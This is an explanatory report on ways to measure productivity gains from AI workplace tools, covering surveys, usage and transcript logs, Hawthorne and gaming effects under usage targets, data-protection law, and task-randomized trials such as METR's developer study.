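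If the firm gives out licences by lottery, it should survey both the staff who get one and those who don't. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a three-week workplace trial in which participants with and without AI coding tools answered the same rating questions at the start and the end, and rated their productivity and energy every day. The firm can compare the two groups' ratings, so staff don't have to guess how their work would have gone otherwise. However, those with the tool may still rate themselves higher because they expect it to help.

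### What the answers are good for

METR's case for surveys is that they are cheap, broad and easy to run inside a company. They can also reveal problems months before they show up in output figures. The main argument against them is that public estimates from surveys have tended to exceed those from field experiments. It is hard to know how much of that gap is exaggeration, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were much better.

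Surveys are a poor way to learn about habits that software can record. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two years of logs from 800 developers and surveyed 62 others. In the logs, AI users wrote and deleted much more code and switched between windows and tasks more often. The survey respondents reported higher productivity but little other change. Because the two groups were different people, the comparison can't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits, but the logs are better evidence of what those habits were.

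Individuals also see only their own part of the work. The other writer of the Financial Times newsletter objects that the value each person creates depends on colleagues, so an individual estimate means little inside a company. This is a strong objection to adding up everyone's estimates to get the firm's total gain. It matters much less when asking staff why they avoid the tool, which tasks it slows down, or whether they feel strained or fear losing skills, because they know things about these subjects that nobody else does.

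Survey trends can be informative even when the estimates themselves are wrong. If staff overstate their time savings by half in both surveys, a reported rise from two hours to three still reflects a real rise of 50%. This only works if they overstate by the same proportion each time, which they may not, particularly if managers start praising teams that report large savings. METR's respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, but they gave both figures in one sitting, so the increase depends on their memory of the earlier year.

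A rough estimate of hours saved can also be enough to decide whether to buy a tool, if the estimate is far above the break-even point. Suppose an employee costs $75 an hour and puts saved time to equally valuable use. A licence at $360 a year pays for itself if it saves about six minutes a week. If staff report saving an hour and a half, the licence would still pay for itself even if they overstated the saving fifteenfold. A coding agent that costs $10,300 a year has to save about two and three-quarter hours a week. If the survey average is three hours, a small overstatement could reverse the decision, so the firm would need an experiment.

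## Reading records of AI use and of work

Most office software keeps records as people work. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they often begin before the organization bought any AI tools, so they can serve as a baseline. The records fall into three kinds.

| Kind of record | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Sessions, prompts, accepted suggestions | Who uses the tool, how often and at what cost | What people used it for, and whether it helped |
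| Content of sessions | Transcripts of chats and agent runs | What people asked for, and roughly how long it would have taken by hand | Work done without AI or with another tool |
| The work itself | Closed tickets, approved documents, merged code, handling times | How much people finished, and how long it took | Whether AI played any part |

### How closely use follows output

Counts of AI use are the easiest records to get and to misread. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. It compared each engineer's commits, which are saved changes to code, with the number of tokens their coding agents used. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.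 When an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10% more commits.

Up to two-fifths of the tokens did not vary with the number of commits that week. Some of those tokens may have been wasted, but staff also reported using agents for analysis, research and planning, which don't necessarily lead to a commit. Token counts are therefore useful for budgeting but a poor measure of output, even where people have no usage target that would give them a reason to inflate the counts.

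Dividing tokens by output gives a misleading measure of efficiency when token use doesn't rise in proportion to output. In a week with twice the usual commits, an engineer used about 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit fell by about 40%. The engineer would look more efficient just because the week had more commits.

Counts of accepted suggestions have a similar weakness, because people may later delete what they accepted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that only 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into commits.

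### Comparing use with finished work

Records of finished work are more informative, but small studies of them can easily miss a gain. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) is a case study of 26,317 commits over two years at NAV IT, a large public-sector organization in Norway. The 25 Copilot users made slightly more commits after adopting the tool, but the change was not statistically significant. Most of them felt a bit more productive, and none felt less productive. The correlation between their perceived productivity gain and the change in their commits was 0.17, not distinguishable from zero.

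The developers may have overestimated the benefit. They may also have gained something that commits don't measure, since some described spending less time stuck on problems and less time on routine typing. The study also had only 25 users, too few to rule out a moderate rise in output. Its clearest finding is that the users were already more active than the 14 non-users before Copilot arrived.

Comparing each person with themselves over time removes lasting differences between people, but people may use AI more and also finish more work in busy weeks. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to separate the effect of Copilot from that of busy weeks, using 43 weeks of records from 16,223 Microsoft engineers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks with none, when their hours of coding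 and web browsing were similar.

They then ran the same analysis on things Copilot should not affect. An engineer's Copilot use predicted a rise of only 1–2% in teammates' pull requests, so shared deadlines probably don't explain the result. Use of Microsoft's assistant in programs such as Word and Excel predicted almost no change in the engineer's own pull requests, which is evidence against a general burst of enthusiasm for AI as the explanation.

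These checks are good for any firm to copy, but they can't rule out that engineers used Copilot more when their tasks were easier. The measure of use also included suggestions Copilot offered. A week of writing new code may prompt more suggestions than a week of hunting for one bug, whether or not the suggestions help.

The choice of unit can determine whether output appears to rise or fall. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) found that most groups of developers with disabilities made fewer commits but modified more code once Copilot became widely available. After finding a rise in pull requests, He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces, switched to other types of change, worked longer hours or spent time on follow-up fixes. A support desk can similarly check whether agents have started opening two tickets for one problem or passing hard cases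 to another team.

Indirect measures of quality need particular care. Sergeyuk and colleagues counted how often developers started debugging, because more debugging may mean more faults. The count fell among developers who didn't use AI and stayed level among those who did. That could mean AI users had more faults to fix, or that they checked their code more carefully.

Recent work also tends to look worse than it is because some of it is unfinished. Heilman and colleagues dealt with this by assigning each pull request to the week it was created and counting only those completed within 28 days, so that pull requests from every week had the same amount of time to be completed.

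### METR's transcript method

Transcripts contain enough detail to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The method works as follows:

1. *Shorten the transcripts.* An AI model summarizes what the agent did between the person's messages, but keeps the changes to code.
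2. *Estimate the time without AI.* A second model reads the shortened transcript and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful results. METR told it to allow no time for failed or abandoned requests, setting up the agent, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
3. *Estimate the time with AI.* METR divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counts once, however many agents the person was using.
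4. *Divide the first time by the second* for each person and day. METR calls the result the time savings factor.
5. *Check the model against people.* METR had 34 human estimates. Four staff members supplied 26 for their own transcripts, and one estimated the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones.

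Suppose an engineer types messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31. These fall in two ten-minute windows, so the time with AI is 20 minutes. If the model estimates that the work would have taken two hours by hand, the speedup factor is 120 / 20, or 6. But if the engineer spent another 20 minutes outside those windows reading the result, the real factor was 3. The method can also understate the factor, because a message that takes five seconds to type can count as ten minutes.

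The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for variation between days. METR calls these figures a *soft upper bound* on how much more productive its staff had become, partly because the model seems to overestimate the time without AI. In most of the 34 checks, its estimate was longer than the human one. It tended to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone gave up and started again in a new session. Staff usually do work they specialize in, so they would finish it faster than the general engineer whose time the model was estimating. When METR asked several of them to estimate their own speedup over a few days, every answer was below the model's figure.

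Task substitution raises the factor further. Of the eight pull requests that one person assessed, 3.5 were work the staff member would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. Suppose someone did 16 hours' worth of work in four hours, a factor of 4. If 47% of that work was worth nothing, 8.5 hours' worth remains and the factor falls to 2.1. The transcript with the highest factor, 196, contained two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which the model estimated would take 13 hours by hand. Without AI, the person might well have skipped that job or looked at three tools.

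The bound is "soft" because the transcripts left out chat assistants and other coding agents, and someone who gained even more from those could have a total gain above the bound. METR thought this unlikely for its own staff. It considers the method precise enough to distinguish no speedup from a tenfold or hundredfold one, but a firm would need another method to distinguish a 5% gain from a 20% one.

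### From AI-assisted tasks to the whole day

Transcripts cover only the part of the day that people spend with AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference:

overall factor = (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / (4 + 4) = 20 / 8 = 2.5

The researcher does in eight hours what would have taken 20 without AI, so the day as a whole has a factor of 2.5.

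The 2.5 is an uplift on new tasks, because the hours come from the current working day. If the researcher had instead spent four hours on each activity *before* AI, the uplift on old tasks would be 8 / (1 + 4), or 1.6.

The same dilution can be applied to METR's seven staff. The last column below assumes an eight-hour day and no gain outside Claude Code.

| Staff member | Average number of main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Factor on those tasks | Factor over eight hours |
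|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | Not applicable |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

D gained more than E or F on AI-assisted tasks but less over the whole day. D and G used Claude Code on only 11 days that month, so their monthly averages would be even lower. The calculation doesn't apply to A, whose time with Claude Code exceeded eight hours.

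### Where the records go wrong

*Private and unlogged tools* make some users look like non-users. The JetBrains system did not record chatbot use, and it showed no AI use for 178 of the 584 engineers whose records the researchers extracted. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* lists activity that its reports leave out, including chat on GitHub's website and use on its mobile app. GitHub also says that network settings can stop records from reaching it.

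Suppose AI raises output by 20%, and 30 of the 100 people with no recorded use actually use AI at work through private accounts. The group's output is then 6% higher than it would be without AI, so recorded users appear to produce about 13% more than the group (120 / 106), not 20% more. A firm should label the whole group "no recorded use" instead of "non-users" and ask about other tools in its survey.

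Guessing AI use from traces in the finished work is even less reliable. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) points out that studies of public code often look for signs such as an agent's name on a commit, and so treat anyone who leaves no such sign as a non-user.

*Agents running in parallel* distort measures of time. Suppose someone runs three agents for the same hour, and they complete work that would have taken six hours without AI. The logs contain three hours of sessions, so dividing by session time gives a factor of 2, while dividing by the person's hour gives 6. METR's windows avoid this error, but they depend on recognizing which messages a person typed, and agents can start other agents with messages that look as if a person typed them. METR checked 100 messages from its heaviest user and found no obvious mistakes.

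*Crediting shared work to one person* hides the time others spend on it. A pull request usually has one named author, although colleagues may have planned, reviewed or repaired it. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. If an author saves three hours but two reviewers each spend an extra hour, the team saves one hour. The firm should therefore add up finished work and hours for the whole team.

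An organization can also credit the tool with too much of the work. Anthropic offers a dashboard that matches lines in merged pull requests with Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after. It leaves out lines that developers have substantially rewritten, and the company describes its figures as deliberately conservative. But the dashboard counts a pull request as AI-assisted if even one line matches, so the share of AI-assisted pull requests doesn't measure how much of the work AI did or how much time it saved.

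A change in what the software logs can look like a change in behaviour. In April 2026, Copilot's main totals began to include command-line use as well as use in code editors, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI activity now included in usage metrics totals and feature breakdowns* (2026). A firm with 10,000 accepted edits in editors and 3,000 on the command line in both March and April would have seen its total rise by 30%, although nobody had changed their habits. Three months later, GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) described fixes for errors that had made some active users appear to consume nothing.

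A new model can have the same effect. At JetBrains, token use was about 45% higher for the same number of commits in weeks on a newly released model. The firm should keep a dated list of such changes and save its raw counts each month. When a definition changes, it can then recalculate the earlier months or start a new series.

### Joining the records

To compare work done with and without AI, a firm has to connect records of AI use to records of work. It can usually do this without giving analysts any names or conversations.

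1. *Attach a task number to each session.* Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task a session served, so that the firm can compare its cost with the task's outcome. Staff could pick the ticket from a list when they open the tool. This needs preparation: only 35% of the commits at JetBrains referred to an issue. The firm should also report how many records it could not match, since exploratory or urgent work may be the least likely to have a number.
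2. *Allow for delay.* At JetBrains, token use was most closely related to commits on the same day, and the relationship disappeared after about four working days. Matching by week was therefore reasonable there. A policy office whose briefings take a month needs a longer period.
3. *Replace names with random codes.* One researcher at JetBrains handled the raw records and replaced the names before sharing them. Analysts need a code only if they want to compare people with their own earlier work. In a small team, a job title and a date may still identify someone, so the firm should remove details it doesn't need.
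4. *Keep labels and discard the text.* A model can read transcripts inside the firm's own systems and return only the type of task, whether it succeeded and the estimated minutes by hand. Anthropic has a model classify Claude Code sessions and checks the labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Outside researchers can work this way too: METR later studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations without receiving the raw transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.
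5. *Link survey answers only with consent.* Stray and colleagues connected commits to survey answers for developers who chose to give their usernames. The JetBrains survey was anonymous, so nobody could compare an engineer's answers with their records.

For a support desk, the joined table might contain only the ticket number, the week, the type of problem, whether any AI use was recorded, the minutes staff spent and whether the customer came back.

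Even a complete table of this kind compares tasks people chose to do with AI with tasks they chose to do without it. Suppose a support desk handles 100 easy tickets that take 10 minutes each and 100 hard ones that take 30, and using the AI tool doesn't change either time. Staff use it on 80 of the easy tickets and 20 of the hard ones. Tickets handled with AI then average 14 minutes and the rest average 26, so the tool appears to cut handling time by 46% even though it has no effect. Comparing tickets of similar difficulty would remove this error, but only if the records show what made them difficult.

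## How being measured changes behaviour

Staff usually know that their employer is evaluating an AI tool, and some may work differently as a result. Surveys and records may then fail to show how work would have gone if nobody were studying it. Researchers call a change in behaviour a *Hawthorne effect* when it is caused by being studied and not by the thing under study. If managers also set targets for the numbers they collect, staff may start *gaming* them, which means raising a number without doing more of what it was meant to measure.

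### The lighting experiments

The Hawthorne effect is named after a Western Electric telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in three departments to find out whether better light raised output. According to the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the light became dimmer. Further experiments with rest breaks, the length of the working day and other conditions ran until 1932 and supposedly had the same result. Many people concluded that the workers had responded to the attention and not to their conditions. John French introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" in 1953, according to *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*.

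Nobody had formally analysed the lighting data, which experts thought had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the data to archives in Milwaukee and Boston and found that the famous pattern was fictional. All the lighting changes took effect on Mondays. Output rose sharply on those days, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low.

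The longer trends are also easy to mistake for a Hawthorne effect, but the summer decline in output was probably seasonal. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the second year, the engineers experimented in only one room, but output rose substantially in the other two as well, and it fell in all three the next summer.

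Levitt and List found weak traces of an effect. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, after allowing for trends and the amount of light. However, this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Output also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

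Other research suggests that being studied can change behaviour, but doesn't establish by how much. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to test for this effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of some effect. The pooled estimate was an odds ratio of 1.17, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 54%. For the randomized trials alone, it was 1.06, which is not clearly distinguishable from no effect. The studies differed too much for either figure to be a sensible correction for an AI trial, so a firm has to design its trial to cancel the effect out.

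### Observation, novelty, expectation and rivalry

People now use the term "Hawthorne effect" loosely for several things that can distort a trial in different directions.

Observation matters most when the two groups get different amounts of it. Suppose AI raises the treatment group's output by 4%, and weekly interviews with researchers raise it by another 2%. If researchers interview only the treatment group, the trial will show a gain of about 6%. If they also interview the control group and it responds in the same way, the difference between the groups will be about 4%, but a before-and-after comparison of the treatment group would still show 6%.

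*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which being measured may have changed behaviour. The researchers had tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups, although public health data showed a decline, and the researchers wondered whether taking part in the trial had caused the rise.

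*Novelty* leads people to try a tool, so a short trial can overstate how much they will use it later. In the six-month Microsoft experiment by Dillon and colleagues, the share of workers using the assistant in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. The time saved on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the study, so it was not just a novelty effect. Workers with the tool also attended more large meetings, mainly in the first month, and the researchers suspect that these were training sessions. First-month figures can therefore include the work of introducing a tool as well as the effect of having it.

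*Expectation* is harder to deal with. A drug trial can use *blinding*, which means giving the control group a pill that looks like the real one so that patients don't know which they are taking. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said blinding was often infeasible with AI because people have to interact with the system openly to do the task. A dummy assistant that gave useless replies would not fool anyone for long, and it would make the real tool look better by wasting the control group's time.

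People who expect AI to help may try harder or judge their own work more generously. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of the AI label alone in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. They asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving its movements in two of the three rounds. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, their accuracy, and their ratings of the mouse's usability and of how demanding the task was did not change.

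In some earlier experiments with sham AI, people reacted faster. In another, they rated their performance more highly although it had not improved. The mouse study was too small to detect a slight effect, and clicking on targets leaves less room for extra effort than writing a report does. So expectation may well distort survey answers more than recorded output, but the evidence is limited.

If people work harder because they expect an AI tool to help, whether that extra effort counts as an error in the measurement depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to buy licences can reasonably count the effort as a benefit if it lasts, but a researcher who wants to know what the AI model itself contributes has to exclude it.

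*Rivalry* makes the tool look less effective than it is. Control-group staff may work harder because they know they are being compared with colleagues who have AI, especially if they fear that it will replace them. This is called the John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who outworked a steam drill. If rivalry raises the control group's output by 3%, a 4% gain from the tool will look like about 1%. Staff who are disappointed not to get a licence may instead make less effort, which makes the tool look more effective than it is.

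| Influence | Usual effect on the estimate | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More observation of the treatment group | Too high | Give both groups the same surveys, meetings and attention |
| Novelty | Too high for long-term use | Run for months and report the first weeks separately |
| Expecting the tool to help | Too high, especially in self-ratings | Use recorded outcomes, and graders who don't know who had AI |
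| Control group trying harder | Too low | Use routine records, and check against staff outside the trial |
| Control group losing heart | Too high | Promise access after the trial |

### Designing the trial around them

The treatment and control groups should get equal attention as well as the same questionnaire. If the treatment group gets a training day and a weekly call with the project team, the control group should get a similar amount of contact about something else.

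Recording should begin well before the rollout, to provide a baseline and give staff time to get used to being recorded. Dillon and colleagues had routine software records for both groups from several months before the rollout. A full year of recording beforehand is better where work is seasonal, as it was at Hawthorne.

The firm should decide in advance how many early weeks to report separately. Suppose an assistant saves four hours a week in the first four weeks, while people are excited, and two hours a week after that. A four-week pilot would measure a saving of four hours a week. A 26-week trial would average (4 × 4 + 22 × 2) / 26, or 2.3 hours, and leaving out the first four weeks would give the lasting figure of two. The report should still include the early weeks because they show the cost of introducing the tool.

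Staff are less likely to change their behaviour in response to outcomes the organization already collects for other purposes, such as closed tickets or handling times, than to a new measure labelled as part of the trial. Existing outcomes also let the firm compare both groups with staff outside the trial. Suppose output rises by 9% in the treatment group, 5% in the control group and 2% among similar staff elsewhere in the firm. The tool's effect is about 4 points if taking part in the trial lifted both groups equally, but about 7 points if only the control group was trying harder. The firm may not be able to tell which happened, so it should report both figures.

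### When use becomes a target

These influences can operate even when nobody gains from a particular result, but targets give people a direct reason to change the numbers. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if they missed it again.

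By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once. But their records had several signs of gaming:

- Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220.
- Each of the last working days of the month accounted for 7–8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for each day in the first half.
- 31% of queries were either exact repeats of something the same person had already asked that month or unrelated to work.

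Employees complained that meeting the target took too much time, and in July headquarters cut it to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as a new rule and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the new target with those still under the old one.

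The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. Other queries fell by about three, which was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12. People still aimed for the target, and 11% of active users now sent exactly 100 queries. But 25% sent more than 110, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18%.

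Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The company had individual sales figures for just over 500 people in eight branches. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch, but eight branches is a small number to compare.

The time saved also seems too small to explain the whole gain. If each query took two minutes, 29 fewer queries would free about an hour a month, or 0.6% of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for more relevant work, or that the rush to meet the target had been crowding out sales work at the end of the month. They could not separate these explanations. They also could not estimate the original target's effect, because it began in every branch at the same time, but the jump in first-time users suggests that it got people to try the tool.

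The usage count was misleading under both targets. Under the first, when someone sent 200 queries, typically only about 138 were new and related to work. After the target changed, a dashboard would have shown use falling by nearly a third, although the number of useful queries had probably changed much less. Any firm that sets a usage target should check for counts that cluster just above it, a rush before the deadline and repeated queries. It is simpler not to set a target for any number that the evaluation depends on.

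### Keeping evaluation separate from appraisal

Staff can react to being measured even without a target, if they think their manager will judge them on the results. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to identify blurred images. After answering, they saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. An evaluator then scored each worker, and a better score improved the chance of being hired again at double the pay. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy, and for some workers also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

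Workers whose use of AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though everyone knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good track records didn't help.

Their worry had some basis. When Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, they gave lower ratings to people who used AI, although the raters' own pay depended only on accuracy. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

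At the medical-device company, pressure on individuals raised recorded use, while among the freelancers it lowered real use. The direction of the effect probably depends on what people think their evaluator wants. Either way, the evaluation no longer measures how staff would have used the tool if nobody had been rating them.

Individual figures are also much less reliable than averages. A trial with 250 people in each group can average out one person's difficult cases or bad month, but an appraisal of one person based on the same records cannot. A firm that ignores individual records can still reach people who need help by offering training to everyone, or to teams where use is low, without ranking anyone.

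The organization should promise in writing, before recording begins, that nobody will use the evaluation data for pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The promise will be more believable if managers see only group results.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most workplace monitoring. It covers records that carry a random code instead of a name if the employer can link the code back to a person. The employer needs a lawful basis for collecting these records. Consent is rarely valid, because staff may not feel free to refuse. Private firms therefore often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of their staff.

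The employer also has to tell people what it records and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the records when it no longer needs them. Systematic monitoring of staff often creates a high risk to people's rights. When such a risk is likely, the employer must assess the risks in writing before the monitoring starts.

The GDPR also generally prohibits using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A firm that told staff it was logging their prompts to evaluate an assistant would therefore find it hard to justify using those logs in appraisals.

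Countries can add their own rules. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

The EU's AI Act is relevant if the firm uses AI to analyse the records, because it classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A model that scores each employee's transcripts would probably fall into this class, while one that only counts types of task across a department probably would not. EU lawmakers have been revising the date when the duties for high-risk systems take effect, so firms need to check the current date.

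Britain has kept similar rules in the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says employers should clearly define the purpose of any monitoring, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, and normally seek the views of workers or their representatives when assessing the risks. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime, so a firm can't avoid a Hawthorne effect by hiding the study. It can instead give all staff the same notice before the baseline period begins, so that any reaction to the announcement has time to fade before the tool arrives.

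## Randomizing tasks

People tend to use AI on the tasks it suits, so the tasks they do without it are a poor comparison. An organization can remove that choice by randomly deciding, for each task, whether the person may use AI. Nobody loses the tool altogether, and even a team of 20 can produce a useful result.

### How the draw works

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, applied this design to AI coding tools at METR. An office could follow much the same steps:

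1. *List the tasks.* Each person lists real work they plan to do soon, in enough detail that someone else could tell when it is finished. METR asked developers to split anything longer than two hours.
2. *Estimate the times.* The person estimates how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. *Draw.* A computer flips a fair coin for each task to decide whether the person may use AI. This has to come after the first two steps, because someone who already knew the result might describe the task or estimate its length differently.
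4. *Do the work.* On tasks drawn for AI, people use whatever tools they find helpful, or none. METR's developers could do their tasks in any order.
5. *Record the time,* including corrections after a colleague's review. Otherwise a sloppy first draft would count as a time saving.
6. *Compare the tasks as drawn.* A task drawn for AI stays in that group even if the person never opened the tool, so the result is the effect of access. Moving it to the other group would bring back the selection effect that the draw removed.

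METR paid its developers by the hour, because a bonus for each finished task might have led them to split tasks or lower their standards.

The tasks also need to be fairly independent. If someone uses AI to work out how a pension rule applies, and then writes a briefing on the same rule without AI, the first task makes the second quicker. This spillover makes the tool look less useful than it is.

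### Why fewer people are enough

Suppose Anna usually needs an hour for a briefing and Ben needs two. If Anna gets AI and Ben doesn't, a useless tool will appear to halve the time. If each of them does half their briefings with AI, Ben's slowness affects both sides of the comparison equally.

The gain in precision can be large. Take 20 people who each do 10 tasks. Assume that people's average times have a standard deviation of 40%, and that the times of one person's tasks have a standard deviation of 60% around that person's average. The standard error of the measured effect is then:

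AI for half the people: √(0.4² + 0.6²/10) × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.20, or 20 points

AI for half of each person's tasks: 0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.085, or 8.5 points

A trial that randomized people would need about 110 of them to match the second figure.

Adjusting for the time estimates narrows the range further, because they account for some of the difference between long and short tasks. If the correlation between estimated and actual times is 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% (0.6²) of the remaining variance, and the standard error falls from 8.5 points to 6.8. In METR's trial, the correlation was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

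More tasks can't make up for an unrepresentative group of people, though. If AI helps some staff far more than others, a thousand tasks from the same 20 volunteers still show only how much AI helps those 20.

### From a coefficient to a percentage

METR analysed its times with a regression, which finds the values of *a*, *b* and *d* that best fit the data:

log(actual time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(estimated time without AI) + error

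Here AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if not, and *b* is the effect of allowing it. Logarithms make that effect proportional, so saving 6 minutes on a 30-minute task counts the same as saving 24 minutes on a 120-minute one.

The trial's estimate of *b* was 0.174. To turn it into a percentage, raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power and subtract 1:

e^0.174 − 1 = 1.19 − 1 = 0.19, or 19% more time

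A coefficient of −0.174 would mean 16% less time, since e^−0.174 is 0.84. Each end of the confidence interval needs the same conversion. The standard error was about 0.079, so the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from 0.174 − 1.96 × 0.079 to 0.174 + 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.019 to 0.329. This converts to 2% to 39% more time.

The regression corrects for a chance difference in task length. Developers had estimated that the tasks on which AI was allowed would take 116 minutes on average without it, against 106 for the rest. A plain comparison of average times, which doesn't correct for this, would have shown tasks taking 34% longer when AI was allowed.

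### Slower work that felt faster

In the trial, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap it found between what developers believed and what was measured still matters to anyone relying on staff estimates.

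| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

(Less time is not quite the same as more speed. Someone who takes 20% less time per task can do 25% more tasks in an hour.)

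Months of direct experience barely changed the developers' minds. Screen recordings suggest that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Others noticed no difference in effort, so this is only a plausible explanation.

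The developers were much better at judging where AI would help than how much time it would save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third. On the other tasks, the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. A firm could therefore trust its staff to choose which tasks to try AI on first, but ignore their estimates of the hours saved.

Errors in reported times don't seem to explain the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 24% based on reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Developers' use of AI also mostly matched the random assignment. In the recordings that researchers labelled, developers prompted no AI model on 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and used AI on three of the 54 tasks where it wasn't. Dividing the coefficient of 0.174 by the difference in use, about 0.78, gives 0.22, which means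 that using AI increased the time a task took by roughly 25%. This estimate is rough because the recordings covered only some of the tasks and the count left out AI that completes code as people type.

How the developers used AI and the setting they worked in may be greater reasons for caution. Several developers said that being in the trial sometimes led them to overuse AI. They also had an average of five years' experience on their own projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, so they would not have had a newcomer's questions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of software work, let alone other jobs.

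Estimates for small subgroups are even less reliable. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to take about 25% less time with AI, which suggested that practice helps. A second developer then corrected an earlier answer and told the researchers that they also had more than 50 hours. Including that developer's tasks moved the estimated time savings to about zero.

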